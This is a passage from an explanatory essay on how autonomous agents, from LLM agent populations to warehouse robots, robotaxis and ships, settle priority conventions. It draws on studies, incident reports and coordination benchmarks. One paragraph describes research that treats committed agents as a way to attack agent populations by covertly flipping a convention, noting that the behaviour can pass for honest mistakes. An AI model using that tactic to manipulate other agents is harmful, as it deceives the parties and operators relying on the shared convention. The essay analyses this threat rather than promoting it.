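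Critics doubt that such groups negotiate anything. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued that the results could equally come from models reproducing experiments described in their training data. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues agreed that more work was needed but cited preliminary results on effects that appear only in populations. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe the line between emergence and retrieval as thin.

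*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found evidence of both retrieval and negotiation. Bin Tareaf gave groups of 24 agents a list of ten names and counted a convention once 95% of the last 50 meetings had matched. Of twelve open-weight models, ten usually formed a convention, and six of those did so in 50 meetings, the minimum the test could register. In the five of these six with full records, all of the first twenty meetings matched, always on the first name in the list. When he gave each agent the list in a different order, the same five models still converged on the same name, but took 75 to 129 meetings. They evidently shared a preference for that name, but needed some negotiation to settle on it without a common list order. They were still far faster than a classical naming-game algorithm, which needed a median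 of 2,076 meetings.

Agents built on the same model may therefore agree on a rule almost at once, but their agreement can depend on trivial details. Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, formed conventions in 90% of runs when its persona was written as a sentence and in none when the same persona was laid out as a table. Bin Tareaf used only models small enough for a single consumer graphics card, so the largest current systems may be less sensitive to such details. Simulations with language models are still unreliable, so *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) uses simple programmed agents, whose mechanisms a researcher can inspect and remove one at a time.

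### Memory and networks

Agents need some memory of past meetings to form a convention. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) ran groups of ten agents on five models. None of the 45 runs without a record of past meetings ended in agreement. When agents had a record, every group agreed completely at some point, but some groups later lost that agreement. Groups running Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, still agreed at the end in only 6 of 18 runs. They did better when they remembered three meetings than when they remembered ten.

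How agents are connected also affects how they form conventions. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight different networks, giving every agent three neighbours. Across 432 runs, agents with longer memory settled more slowly in decentralised networks, where any two agents were only a few links apart. They settled faster in networks with tight local clusters or a few central connections, but the groups there tended to settle on several rival conventions instead of one. Agents that linked different parts of a network coordinated less well, as one would expect if their neighbours followed different conventions.

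The same experiment gives some support to Young's account of how agents learn. A match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50, so a name chosen by a share *b* of the partners an agent remembers has an expected payoff of 100*b* − 50(1 − *b*). The expected payoff is 40 points for a name that 60% of partners used and −5 for one that 30% used. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that this calculation, known as fictitious play, described the agents' choices well. Much as in adaptive play, the agents seemed to respond more to what their partners had been doing than to which of their own choices had earned points.

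### Committed minorities

A small group that refuses to follow an established convention can also overturn it. In one of Bin Tareaf's runs, all 24 agents had settled on a name when six of them began to insist on another. After 162 meetings (13 or 14 per agent), the new name had taken over completely. He cautions that this is one run of one model, chosen because it converges, and offers it only as an illustration.

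His results across all twelve models are less consistent. In experiments with people, a minority had to make up 21 to 25% of the group to overturn a convention. He could estimate this threshold for seven of the models, and none of the estimates fell in that range. Two models switched conventions at 20%, and five needed 30% or more. In two others, the convention survived every minority he tried, up to 40%.

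Suppose northbound robots go first in the narrow aisle by convention, but one fleet's southbound robots never wait. Once they make up more than 3/14, or about 21%, of southbound traffic, a northbound robot that cannot tell them from the rest does better to wait. The other southbound robots then find the way clear and start going too, and the convention flips. A larger penalty for jams lets a smaller fleet take the right of way by causing a few of them. If the penalty is 100 instead of 10, the threshold drops to 3/104, or just under 3%.

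A fleet might deliberately shift a convention by using committed agents, which keep to one choice whatever their partners do. *Indirect tipping* (2026) treats such agents as a way to attack agent populations. In its version of the naming game, the other agents cannot tell which partners are committed and see only the record of their own meetings. A published rule would make such an attack easier to recognise, because a robot that kept going out of turn would be breaking a known rule. Where a convention has emerged without a published rule, the same behaviour could pass for a mistake or an honest attempt to start a better convention.

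### Whether emergence can replace rule-setting

Written rules may still be useful when agents can form conventions by themselves, because chance can determine which convention emerges. In the equal-traffic junction, chance decided which direction went first. That is harmless if every robot travels both ways equally often. It matters more to a firm whose robots always head south loaded and return north empty, because under a northbound-first convention its loaded robots are always the ones that wait.

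When nobody sets the rule, robots can also settle on the worse of two conventions. In the wide aisle, for example, keeping left might be quicker, so that two robots that both keep left earn 3 each, while two that both keep right earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the one on the left has to back out and loses 5, while the other gets 0. Keeping left is then the better choice only if more than 70% of the other robots do it, so it takes more mistakes to move the group away from keeping right than away from keeping left. In Young's model, the convention that takes more mistakes to leave is the one that prevails in the long run. The robots would therefore spend most of their time earning 2, whereas a rule-setter could get them 3 by telling them all to keep left.

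An efficient convention can still be unfair. In the junction with uneven traffic, the busier direction goes first, and a car on the quieter road may have to wait a long time. Mashayekhi and colleagues addressed this by adding "guilt". If another car's accumulated penalty for waiting exceeded a car's own by more than 4, the car deducted half of the excess over 4 from the value of going first, so a difference of 6 led to a deduction of 1. This reduced the number of cars with the longest delay, six ticks, from 650 to 425. The researchers designed this adjustment themselves rather than leaving it to emerge among the cars, and they switched it on only after the cars had settled on a convention, because otherwise the system might never have stabilised.

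*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when models of different strength play the naming game together, the stronger model's choice takes over. Larger models stick more firmly to the majority choice in the meetings they remember. A firm that could afford the larger model might therefore set the rule for everyone else without their agreement.

Agents that seldom meet may not share a convention. Saab and Abdallah compared two ways of pairing agents in groups that mixed four models. When a controller paired only agents with similar preferences, groups with memory ended in agreement in 21 of 126 runs. When it arranged the same number of meetings at random, that rose to 78. Random pairing among the same participants raised the figure only to 31, so part of the gain came from spreading the meetings more evenly. Warehouse robots have a similar problem because they mostly meet others in their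 own building. Two buildings could each run smoothly under opposite rules, and nobody would notice until a robot moved from one to the other.

The conflicts that occur while a convention is forming may be the greatest obstacle for vehicles. When two software agents fail to match, they may only need to try again. But if robots in the narrow aisle start by choosing at random with equal odds, they jam in a quarter of their meetings. A drone operator could not accept a crash rate close to that of the simulated junction's first 20,000 ticks.

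Developers can avoid real crashes by letting agents learn a convention in simulation and then installing it. But if two firms simulated the equal-traffic junction separately, they would end up with opposite conventions about half the time. Somebody therefore has to decide which simulation to run and make sure every fleet uses its outcome, which amounts to setting a rule.

The best argument for letting conventions emerge is that they can adapt to local conditions. Mashayekhi and colleagues made the east-west road at their uneven junction busier than the north-south road after 44,000 ticks. Within about 6,000 ticks, the cars had reversed their convention too. A fixed rule giving priority to north-south traffic would have kept delaying cars on the busier road. In their simulation, the learned conventions also cut average travel time by 18.55% compared with traffic lights that respond to waiting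 cars.

A written rule could also adapt to traffic by giving priority to whichever road is busier. It would switch as soon as the other road became busier, without 6,000 ticks of relearning. But whoever writes the rule has to know in advance that traffic volume matters, and both cars need the same traffic count. Learning is more useful when designers don't yet know which conditions matter. They could run many simulations, compare the resulting conventions on delay and fairness, and publish the best one for every fleet to adopt.

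## What makes a rule unambiguous

A published priority rule does little good if two agents can apply it and reach different verdicts. Under the rule "the robot with the more urgent load goes first", for example, each robot in the aisle may think its own load is the urgent one. An unambiguous rule is a function in the mathematical sense, so agents that apply it to the same inputs always get the same output. The inputs are facts that all the parties can observe, and the output is exactly one of the agents that want the same thing.

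### Four tests

A designer can check a rule with four tests:

1. The rule decides every case that can arise.
2. All the agents can observe the facts it uses.
3. It has a tie-break for agents that its main test leaves equal.
4. Some agent always eventually moves.

The rule "northbound first" settles every head-on meeting between robots in a north-south aisle, but it doesn't apply in an east-west one. "Loaded first" applies in both, but a closed lid may hide a robot's load, and the rule still needs a tie-break for when both robots are loaded or both are empty. Serial numbers work well as a tie-break because one is always lower, unless both firms have issued the same number. In that case, the rule also has to compare something else, such as the firms' names.

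Choosing one agent does not guarantee that it moves. If the robot with the right of way has a flat battery, the other robots obey the rule and wait, and the aisle stays blocked. A time limit can help, for example by passing the right of way to the next robot after ten seconds without movement. A rule that passes all four tests can still leave some agents waiting indefinitely, which computer scientists call starvation. If loaded robots always go first, traffic keeps moving, but an empty robot at a busy aisle may never get a turn.

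### Clarity, simplicity and fairness

"The lower serial number goes first" is clear and simple but unfair, because the same robot wins every time. "The robot in greater need goes first" is simple and arguably fair, but unclear. A third rule might compare how long each robot has waited today, subtract the time it lost to its own breakdowns, and settle ties by serial number. This rule is complicated, but it is clear as long as both robots have the same records. Programs can follow long rules easily, so simplicity matters less for them than for human drivers. But engineers at different firms are still more likely to implement a simple rule in the same way.

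In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) draws a similar distinction between how detailed a law is and when it gets its content. He calls a law a rule if it has its content before people act, such as a speed limit of 50, and a standard if it gets its content only afterwards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Robots in an aisle need a rule in this sense, however many clauses it has, because they need a verdict before either one moves.

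### Four cars at a junction

Under "yield to the right", a driver at a junction without signs gives way to any car approaching from the right. This settles who goes first whenever two cars meet from neighbouring roads. But if cars arrive from the south, east, north and west at the same moment, each has another car on its right, so the rule requires all four to wait and none can move.

The problem does not arise with only three cars. If nobody comes from the west, the car from the north has a clear road on its right and goes first, followed by the car from the east and then the one from the south. A designer who tests the rule in light traffic may therefore never see it fail. If each road has a waiting car 10% of the time, independently of the others, all four have one at once 0.01% of the time. If each has one 50% of the time, all four do about 6% of the time.

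The rule fails because it compares cars two at a time, and the comparisons can form a circle. A rule that gives each car a different number and picks the highest cannot fail this way, because any finite set of different numbers has a highest one. Another fix is to let the car from the north go first whenever all four roads are occupied. This gets the traffic moving, but if there is a queue on the north road, every car in it goes before the cars on the other three roads.

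At American four-way stops, the first car to arrive goes first, and drivers yield to the right only to break a tie. Four cars therefore get stuck only if they all arrive together. But the drivers, or their software, have to agree on who arrived first.

### Who arrived first?

Suppose robot A reaches the aisle 0.1 seconds before robot B. Each robot measures the gap with its own sensors, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. A robot gets the order wrong if its error exceeds 0.1 seconds, or one standard deviation, in the wrong direction, which has a probability *e* of 15.9%. The robots disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 2 × 0.159 × 0.841, or about 27%.

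| True gap | Chance that a given robot gets the order wrong | Verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 30.9% | 42.7% |
| 0.1 s | 15.9% | 26.7% |
| 0.2 s | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 s | 0.13% | 0.27% |

When two robots arrive 0.1 seconds apart, they disagree slightly more than 25.5% of the time, the rate at which a rule starts to earn less than random choice with the aisle's payoffs. When they arrive 0.3 seconds apart, they disagree in about one meeting in 370. How well the rule works therefore depends on how often robots arrive almost together. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 5 seconds, robots disagree in only about 1.1% of meetings.

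The rule could treat arrivals within half a second of each other as a tie and let the northbound robot go first, but the overall rate of disagreement would stay at about 1.1%. The robots would agree when they arrive almost together, but they could disagree about whether the gap was more or less than half a second. When the gap is exactly half a second, they apply different clauses half the time. The clauses conflict only if the northbound robot arrived second, so the robots reach different verdicts in a quarter of these meetings.

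A better solution is to give both robots the same reading. A sensor at the aisle could record the order of arrival and send it to both, or the robots could exchange their estimates and use the average. If they cannot communicate, each robot could go immediately only if it estimates that it arrived at least 0.3 seconds before the other. If neither has moved after two seconds, the northbound robot goes. The chance that both go immediately is below two in a million, whatever the true gap, but the robots lose two seconds in most close meetings.

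### A token scheme for lane changes

Cars can avoid estimating each other's arrival times if they keep counts that other cars can look up. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) uses such counts to decide which car has priority when one wants to change lanes. The cars move on a grid in time steps. At each step, a car uses a ranked list of ten requirements to choose its intended action. Two cars conflict if their intended actions would make them overlap or would leave the one behind without a safe way to stop.

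To change lanes, a car sends a request to every conflicting car nearby that is level with it or behind it. Each car has a token count, which rises by one for each step without progress and returns to zero when the car makes progress. A car has priority if it has more tokens than every car it has exchanged requests with, and ID numbers break ties. Suppose car A has four tokens and is trying to move into the lane of car B, which has one. A wins and may change lanes if the move also passes a safety check, while B has to brake. If B makes no progress in that step, its count rises to two, which improves its chances in the next conflict.

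The scheme can make a car wait needlessly, because each car looks only at its own conflicts. Suppose A conflicts with B, and B conflicts with C, but A and C do not conflict. If A has five tokens, B three and C one, then C gives way to B even though B is giving way to A.

Cai and colleagues prove that cars following the protocol never collide, however heavy the traffic is. The proof relies on a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as possible until the car stops. At the start, every car can carry out this plan safely. The protocol then permits only actions that avoid a collision in the current step and leave every car's backup plan safe. So if all the cars have a safe backup plan at one step, they still have one at the next, and so on for as long as they drive.

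Their proof that every car eventually reaches its destination holds only in sparse traffic. On a grid of streets, cars can fill a loop so completely that each waits for the one in front. To prevent this, the whole network must hold fewer than *M* − 1 cars, where *M* is the number of grid points in the smallest loop, not counting junctions. If that loop has 40 such points, the network can hold at most 38 cars. Cai and colleagues call this limit conservative. In simulations that exceeded it, with 100 runs on each of three maps, no cars collided or deadlocked. On average, between 36% and 77% of the cars arrived within the 250 steps, depending on the map. New cars kept entering, so some of the others may have entered too late to arrive.

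Both proofs assume that every car follows the protocol, that messages and token counts contain no errors, and that each car has full information about its surroundings. They also assume traffic lights at every junction, so cars never use the tokens to decide who crosses first. The model has no pedestrians or cyclists. The guarantees might not hold if a car from another firm ignored requests or overstated its token count. The useful part for the aisle is the ranking, which puts the robot that has waited longest first and breaks ties by ID number.

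### Precise rules and open standards

Someone has to work out all these details before the first meeting, and Kaplow's analysis helps to show when that is worthwhile. Lawmakers work out the content of a rule in advance, whereas the people who have to comply with a standard, and any court that judges them, have to work out what it requires each time. Writing a rule is therefore more worthwhile when the same situation comes up often.

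Suppose a priority rule costs 10,000 to design and 0.01 per meeting to apply, while a standard such as "give way when reasonable" costs 1,000 to draft and 1 per meeting to interpret. The rule becomes cheaper overall after about 9,100 meetings, which a large warehouse might reach quickly.

Kaplow also argues that people's conduct is more likely to reflect the law when they can easily find out what it requires before they act. This matters even more for two robots that have to decide within a second. A court ruling months later that A should have given way may settle who pays for the damage, but it comes too late to prevent the jam.

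Rules can cover cases they shouldn't and miss cases they should. A "northbound first" rule, for example, would send an empty robot ahead of a southbound one carrying a fire extinguisher to a fire. A standard would let the robots take the fire into account, provided both knew about it and gave it the same weight.

### The collision rules for ships

The 1972 international collision rules for ships combine precise rules with open standards. A ship is overtaking if it approaches another from more than 22.5 degrees behind a line straight out from the other's side, and it has to keep clear. When two power-driven ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side gives way. If they meet head-on, both turn to starboard. A ship that is unsure whether it is overtaking has to assume that it is. As a result, if two ships classify a meeting differently, it is more likely that both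 will try to keep clear than that neither will.

Other parts of the collision regulations rely on judgement. Ships must act in ample time and with regard to good seamanship. Rule 2, which Knowledge of Sea's *Rule of the Road (COLREG)* reproduces, holds crews responsible for neglecting any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by special circumstances. It also allows them to depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

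The crossing rule works like "yield to the right", so it can form the same kind of circle. If three ships converge on one point from evenly spaced directions, each has another on its starboard side, so each should keep clear of one ship while holding its course for another. The precise rules are written only for two ships, so the crews have to rely on seamanship. They have more room to do this than drivers at a junction because a ship can usually turn away.

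Engineers have translated part of the collision rules into requirements for software. *Maritime Autonomous Ship Systems*, by the British engineering firm BMT, describes the firm's guide to what a system has to do to comply with the rules. Britain's Naval Authority Group used these requirements to extract rules for certifying autonomous vessels, with tests in simulation. A program can easily check whether an angle exceeds 22.5 degrees. "Ample time" is harder to check because a developer first has to replace it with a number. If one firm's ships start to turn at two miles and another's at one mile, both firms may consider their ships compliant, but the first firm's software may predict that the other ship won't give way.

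The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. The code applies to large cargo ships on international routes from July 1, 2026 (IMO, 2026). It is voluntary for at least two years, but IMO intends to make it mandatory later. It sets goals for what a ship's systems should achieve and defines a "fallback state", which a ship enters when it can no longer stay within the limits of its planned operation. The code supplements existing IMO instruments, so autonomous ships must still follow the collision rules.

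Starting with goals makes sense if regulators don't yet know enough to write good rules. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records a view that substantial new matters should wait for an "experience-building phase". Delegates also warned against creating barriers while the technology is still changing. The committee plans to move from general provisions on training crews and remote operators to guidance, and eventually to mandatory standards.

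The safety code for autonomous ships leaves some doubt about who makes decisions. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, points out that an advanced draft defined autonomous functions as working without human intervention but also required human oversight and control. The draft acknowledged this contradiction but did not resolve it. In practice, a ship's system may identify what a rule requires and still have to wait for a person to approve the manoeuvre.

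### Waiting for permission in San Francisco

Robotaxis had this problem on December 20, 2025, when a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars may also request confirmation from remote staff that this is the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported one resident's account of five Waymos crowding the junction outside his apartment.

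A modest shortage of staff can cause long delays. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 come in, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach the front. These numbers are illustrative, since Waymo's account does not give the actual rates.

The four-way-stop rule was clear enough, but some cars could not act on it until a person answered their confirmation request, and nothing guaranteed a timely answer. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* quotes a Waymo attorney, Allison Drutchas, who said that a car should sometimes "trust its opinion and proceed" without an answer. Waymo had used these confirmation checks successfully in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively.

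Some robotaxis also blocked others. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggests that staff might have to free certain cars before others could move. That is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. A rule for the order in which cars leave a jam would help, but each car would need information about which others it was blocking.

### Robotaxi standoffs

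On December 6, two weeks before the blackout, three Waymos blocked a narrow residential street in San Francisco. CarExpert's *Video shows why robotaxis won't be replacing regular drivers anytime soon* quotes Waymo as saying that two of them had made "minor contact at low speed". According to InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!*, the third car was facing the other way and stopped too. A later video appears to show a technician getting into one car and moving it.

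InsideEVs explains that a Waymo makes a controlled stop if it detects unusual force or cannot recover on its own. Remote specialists can then suggest a route but cannot steer the car. If the contact triggered such a stop, a fallback that was safe for each car left the street blocked. All three cars belonged to Waymo, so conflicting rules from rival firms cannot explain the standoff. Some standoffs end without outside help. Miami New Times describes a 21-second video in which two Waymos face each other at a Miami Beach junction until one turns right.

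Cars from three companies got in each other's way in Austin, Texas, on October 25, 2026, according to the date in 610 KONA's *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street [VIDEO]*, a radio station's report based on social media posts. A Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab were heading the same way along a narrow street lined with parked cars when they met a robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary. According to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, the Cybercab was stuck behind parked cars. The Zoox backed up until it ran out of room, while the Waymo kept advancing although it seemed to have space to pass. The video ends before the standoff is resolved.

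凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a post on a Chinese news portal, instead reports that the Cybercab reversed to make way. It attributes the jam to the companies' separate algorithms, which cannot negotiate priority with one another. This is plausible, but the video can't confirm it. One viewer suggested that the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for the back of a car it was following. That would be a perception error, which a shared priority rule would not have prevented.

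Videos like these show what the cars did but not why. A car may stand still because it has no rule for the situation, its rule requires it to wait, it has misread the scene, or it is waiting for remote staff. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need logs of what each car detected, which rule it applied and what it predicted the others would do.

A later case in Austin began with an identifiable driving error. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reports that a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between it and another Waymo. A priority rule that assumes every car is in its proper lane may not cover such a case.

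### Cases nobody foresaw

Precise rules leave gaps because nobody can list every situation in advance. Axios reports that several Zoox robotaxis got stuck in an area of Las Vegas that police activity had blocked. Resolving the problem took about ten minutes, even with remote assistance. An experienced driver, or an agent with a more open instruction, might have improvised.

However, improvising works badly when several agents do it separately. If two robots meet in an aisle full of smoke and each does what seems sensible, they are back in the coordination game that the rule was supposed to solve. Designers can prepare for many unusual cases by ranking the exceptions in advance. A warehouse might use this list:

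1. An emergency robot goes before any other.
2. A robot already in the aisle goes before one at the entrance.
3. The robot that has waited longest goes first.
4. The robot with the lower serial number goes first.

The robots apply the clauses in order until one decides which robot has priority. If an emergency robot arrives while a delivery robot is in the aisle, this list makes the delivery robot back out, which may take longer than letting it finish. Swapping the first two clauses would let it finish, but the emergency robot might then have to wait behind a slow delivery. A ranked list lets designers settle this trade-off before an emergency.

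Each exception also adds a fact that all the agents must observe. An emergency robot needs a signal that others can recognise and that ordinary robots cannot easily fake. Every fleet also needs the same list of exceptions, since a clause about ambulances does not help if only some of the agents have learned it.

A rule can include a fallback for cases that no clause covers. "Stop and call for help" is a reasonable start, but it can leave everyone stuck, as the San Francisco cases show. A better fallback also states who moves if help does not come. For example, if neither robot has moved after thirty seconds, the one with the higher serial number could reverse to the nearest wide place, provided its path is clear.

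Even this will sometimes be wrong, so agents need some freedom to depart from the rule to avoid immediate danger, as ships do under Rule 2. In the aisle, a robot should be free to wait when it has the right of way, but not to go when it doesn't, because waiting causes a delay while going out of turn can cause a jam. At sea, an unexpected manoeuvre by the ship with priority can itself be dangerous, so the collision rules normally require that ship to hold its course and speed. Operators can record each departure and use an open standard to judge afterwards whether it was reasonable. If the same kind of case recurs, they can write a clause for it.

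## When agents were trained on different rules

Firms write down some priority rules, but many agents learn theirs from practice or examples, and nobody may ever put those rules into words. Two fleets trained by different firms can each run smoothly in their own warehouses and still block each other the first time they share an aisle.

### Why separate training produces different rules

Developers often train a program by pairing it with copies of itself, which is called self-play. If a firm trains its aisle robots this way, a slight early tendency for northbound robots to go first, arising by chance, may grow until they always do. Each robot then averages 2 per meeting, the most the game allows, so more training can't improve the result. A second firm can run the same program from a different random starting point and end up with southbound robots going first. Its robots also average 2,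 so neither firm can tell from its score that another rule was possible.

Cross-play exposes the difference by pairing agents from separate builds or training runs. Researchers call the task zero-shot coordination if the partners have had no prior contact or practice. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) calculate two agents' cross-play score by having them play in both roles and averaging the results. In the aisle, each robot therefore heads north in half the meetings. The table gives the average payoff per robot.

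| | Partner uses "northbound first" | Partner uses "southbound first" |
|---|---|---|
| Robot uses "northbound first" | 2 | −5 |
| Robot uses "southbound first" | −5 | 2 |

When the rules differ, half the meetings end in a jam and half in a needless wait, so the average score is 7 less than the self-play score. If each training run is equally likely to produce either rule, robots from two independent runs average −1.5 when they meet, which is less than robots with no rule score.

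### An ambulance on a two-lane road

Hammond and colleagues tested this with rules of the road. They gave extra training to two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, and the researchers checked them by hand.

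In each simulation, an ambulance approached two cars from behind on a two-lane road. An image-reading model described the scene in words, and each driving model chose an action such as moving to the right lane. The researchers counted a failure whenever the cars' conflicting moves blocked the ambulance. This happened in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) when two GPT-3.5 models without the extra training drove the cars.

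The researchers call the experiment simple and caution that it may not reflect real driving, with its complex sensors and continuous steering. They also report no pair in which both models had learned the same rule, so some of the failures could come from the extra training itself rather than from the difference between the rules. Because the models are so old, the failure rate is weak evidence about current systems. But the experiment illustrates the problem well, because if each car obeys its own rule, there is a car in each lane and the ambulance cannot pass.

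### Nine tests for language models

Hayler and colleagues ran a much broader study with newer models. They used small games that each isolate one difficulty of coordination, and they regard success in these games as necessary but not sufficient for real-world coordination. Some agents, called "text agents", read a description of the situation and choose one move at a time. The table shows how often pairs of text agents running the same model failed badly, based on 50 or 100 games per pair.

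| Game | What the two agents have to do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal which animal is present, or pay to reveal it | 53% | 9% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Play a similar signalling game for ten rounds | 4% | 16% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted | Do the same with scrambled signals | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card through a move, with one best code | 23% | 10% |
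| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Do the same with two equally good codes | 21% | 20% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | 14% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends through a gap that holds one agent | 0% | 2% |
| Matrix Game | Choose a matching row and column in a payoff grid | 34% | 22% |
| Permuted Levers | Pick the same lever, though each sees different numbers | 2% | 2% |

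In Cat and Dog, Alice sees an animal that a wall hides from Bob. She can turn on a light for him without losing points, or leave it off. The pair gains 10 points if Bob names the right animal and loses 10 if he names the wrong one. Alice can also remove the wall, which takes away 5 points but lets Bob see the answer, so the pair ends up with 5. Either player can quit for a small reward.

"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good codes, and either earns the full 10 if both players use it. If *q* is the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intended, signalling earns an average of 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 20*q* − 10. This is more than the 5 from removing the wall only if *q* is above 75%. With a stranger, *q* is about 50%, so Alice should remove the wall.

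Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then chose "on means cat", reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob in the same game, called "on means dog" the natural convention because a light is an active warning. Gemini 3 Pro did well with copies of itself because it used its code consistently, but this didn't help it with a partner that used the opposite code.

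Other models had no stable code of their own. GPT-5.2 normally removed the wall in about 75% of cases. When the experimenters told it that its partner was an identical copy, that rate fell to about 5%, and it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it had seen. GPT-5.2 acted as if it and its copy would share a natural convention, but it did not follow one itself.

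Hayler and colleagues also tested "code agents", which write a complete program for both roles before the game starts. In Cat and Dog, these programs scored an average of 9.75 when paired with copies of themselves, 2.41 with another program by the same model, and −0.51 with programs by other models. The models had been told that their programs would meet independently written partners and that incompatible conventions often caused failure.

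Many of these programs paired signals with animals by alphabetical or list order. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which gave the opposite code. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. A tie-break that compares the names of robots' owners would also need to specify the language and spelling.

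The same kind of mismatch occurred in a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints. Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint that pointed to a useful card and a useless one. GPT-5.2 assumed, as many experienced human players do, that a partner points only to useful cards, so it played the useless card and the pair lost.

### Do more capable models do better?

More capable models did not reliably avoid the trap in Cat and Dog. Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, usually removed the wall, but the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal it saw. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer and more capable than GPT-5.2, removed the wall only 6 to 11% of the time.

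Longer reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that with more reasoning, small models were more likely to invent a shared convention and assume that the partner would follow it. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort and removed it 74% of the time at high effort. The rate for xAI's Grok 4.5 rose from 26% to 49%. These results suggest that some recent models can recognise the problem if they reason for long enough, but a firm cannot count on its partner using one.

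### The narrow tunnel

Of the nine games, Narrow Tunnel is the most like the aisle. Two agents start at opposite ends of a short tunnel and have to swap places, but the middle tile holds only one agent. If both try to enter it at once, neither moves. The pair loses 1 point per turn until both are through, and the best programs scored −5. Mistakes are less serious than in the aisle, because a failed attempt wastes a turn but causes no damage. The researchers based the game on a 2024 video in which two Waymo cars hesitate at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through.

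Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the agent heading left goes first, while GPT-5.2 wrote one in which the agent heading right goes first. Both rules pass the tests for an unambiguous rule, and each program came with an explanation of why its choice was natural. The next table gives the average scores of programs by five models.

| Author of the program | With itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
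|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −5.00 | −68.33 | −34.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −5.00 | −5.00 | −17.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.33 | −5.67 | −13.33 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.17 | −5.17 | −17.06 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −36.83 | −36.83 | −26.94 |

Claude Opus 4.5's programs scored perfectly when paired with copies of themselves, but different Opus programs paired with each other had the worst score of any model, −68.33. That score comes from only three pairs, and is what they would average if one pair passed smoothly and the other two stood still for 100 turns. The model's programs evidently used different rules on different occasions, much as separate training runs produce different rules. Gemini 3 Pro's programs used consistent rules, but a developer who tested them only with each other would not have learned that they get stuck with other models' programs.

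Text agents handled the tunnel far better, as the low failure rates in the first table show. They make a new choice each turn, so they may find it easier to back off after a failed attempt. But the text agents in the tunnel tests were copies of the same model, so the results don't show how well agents from different companies would do.

In Brittle Bridge, three models each came up with a different way to decide who crosses first. Grok 4.1 Fast let player 0 lead, which works only if the players have numbers. DeepSeek V3.2 compared the players' past actions, which gives no answer if both have acted the same way. GPT-5.2 had the players back off at random until one of them entered alone. Grok's programs scored −9 with themselves but about −173 with other models' programs, because a collapse deducts 1,000 points.

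### Tests that found little or no gap

Agents trained separately are sometimes compatible. In *Nocturne* (2022), Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues trained simulated cars on road scenes rebuilt from recordings of real traffic. When they paired cars from different training runs, they found no marked drop in performance. The result deserves weight because one of the authors, Jakob Foerster, also co-wrote the study by Hayler and colleagues and has done much of the research on performance drops between separately trained agents.

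However, the trained cars still coordinated much less well than human drivers. Frequent crashes from other causes can hide the effect of conflicting conventions, and the gap might appear once the cars drive well enough for conventions to matter. Another possible explanation is that lanes and destinations on real roads already rule out many of the alternatives that an empty grid allows. If so, the gap would stay small on ordinary roads and be larger in places without markings, such as a warehouse aisle.

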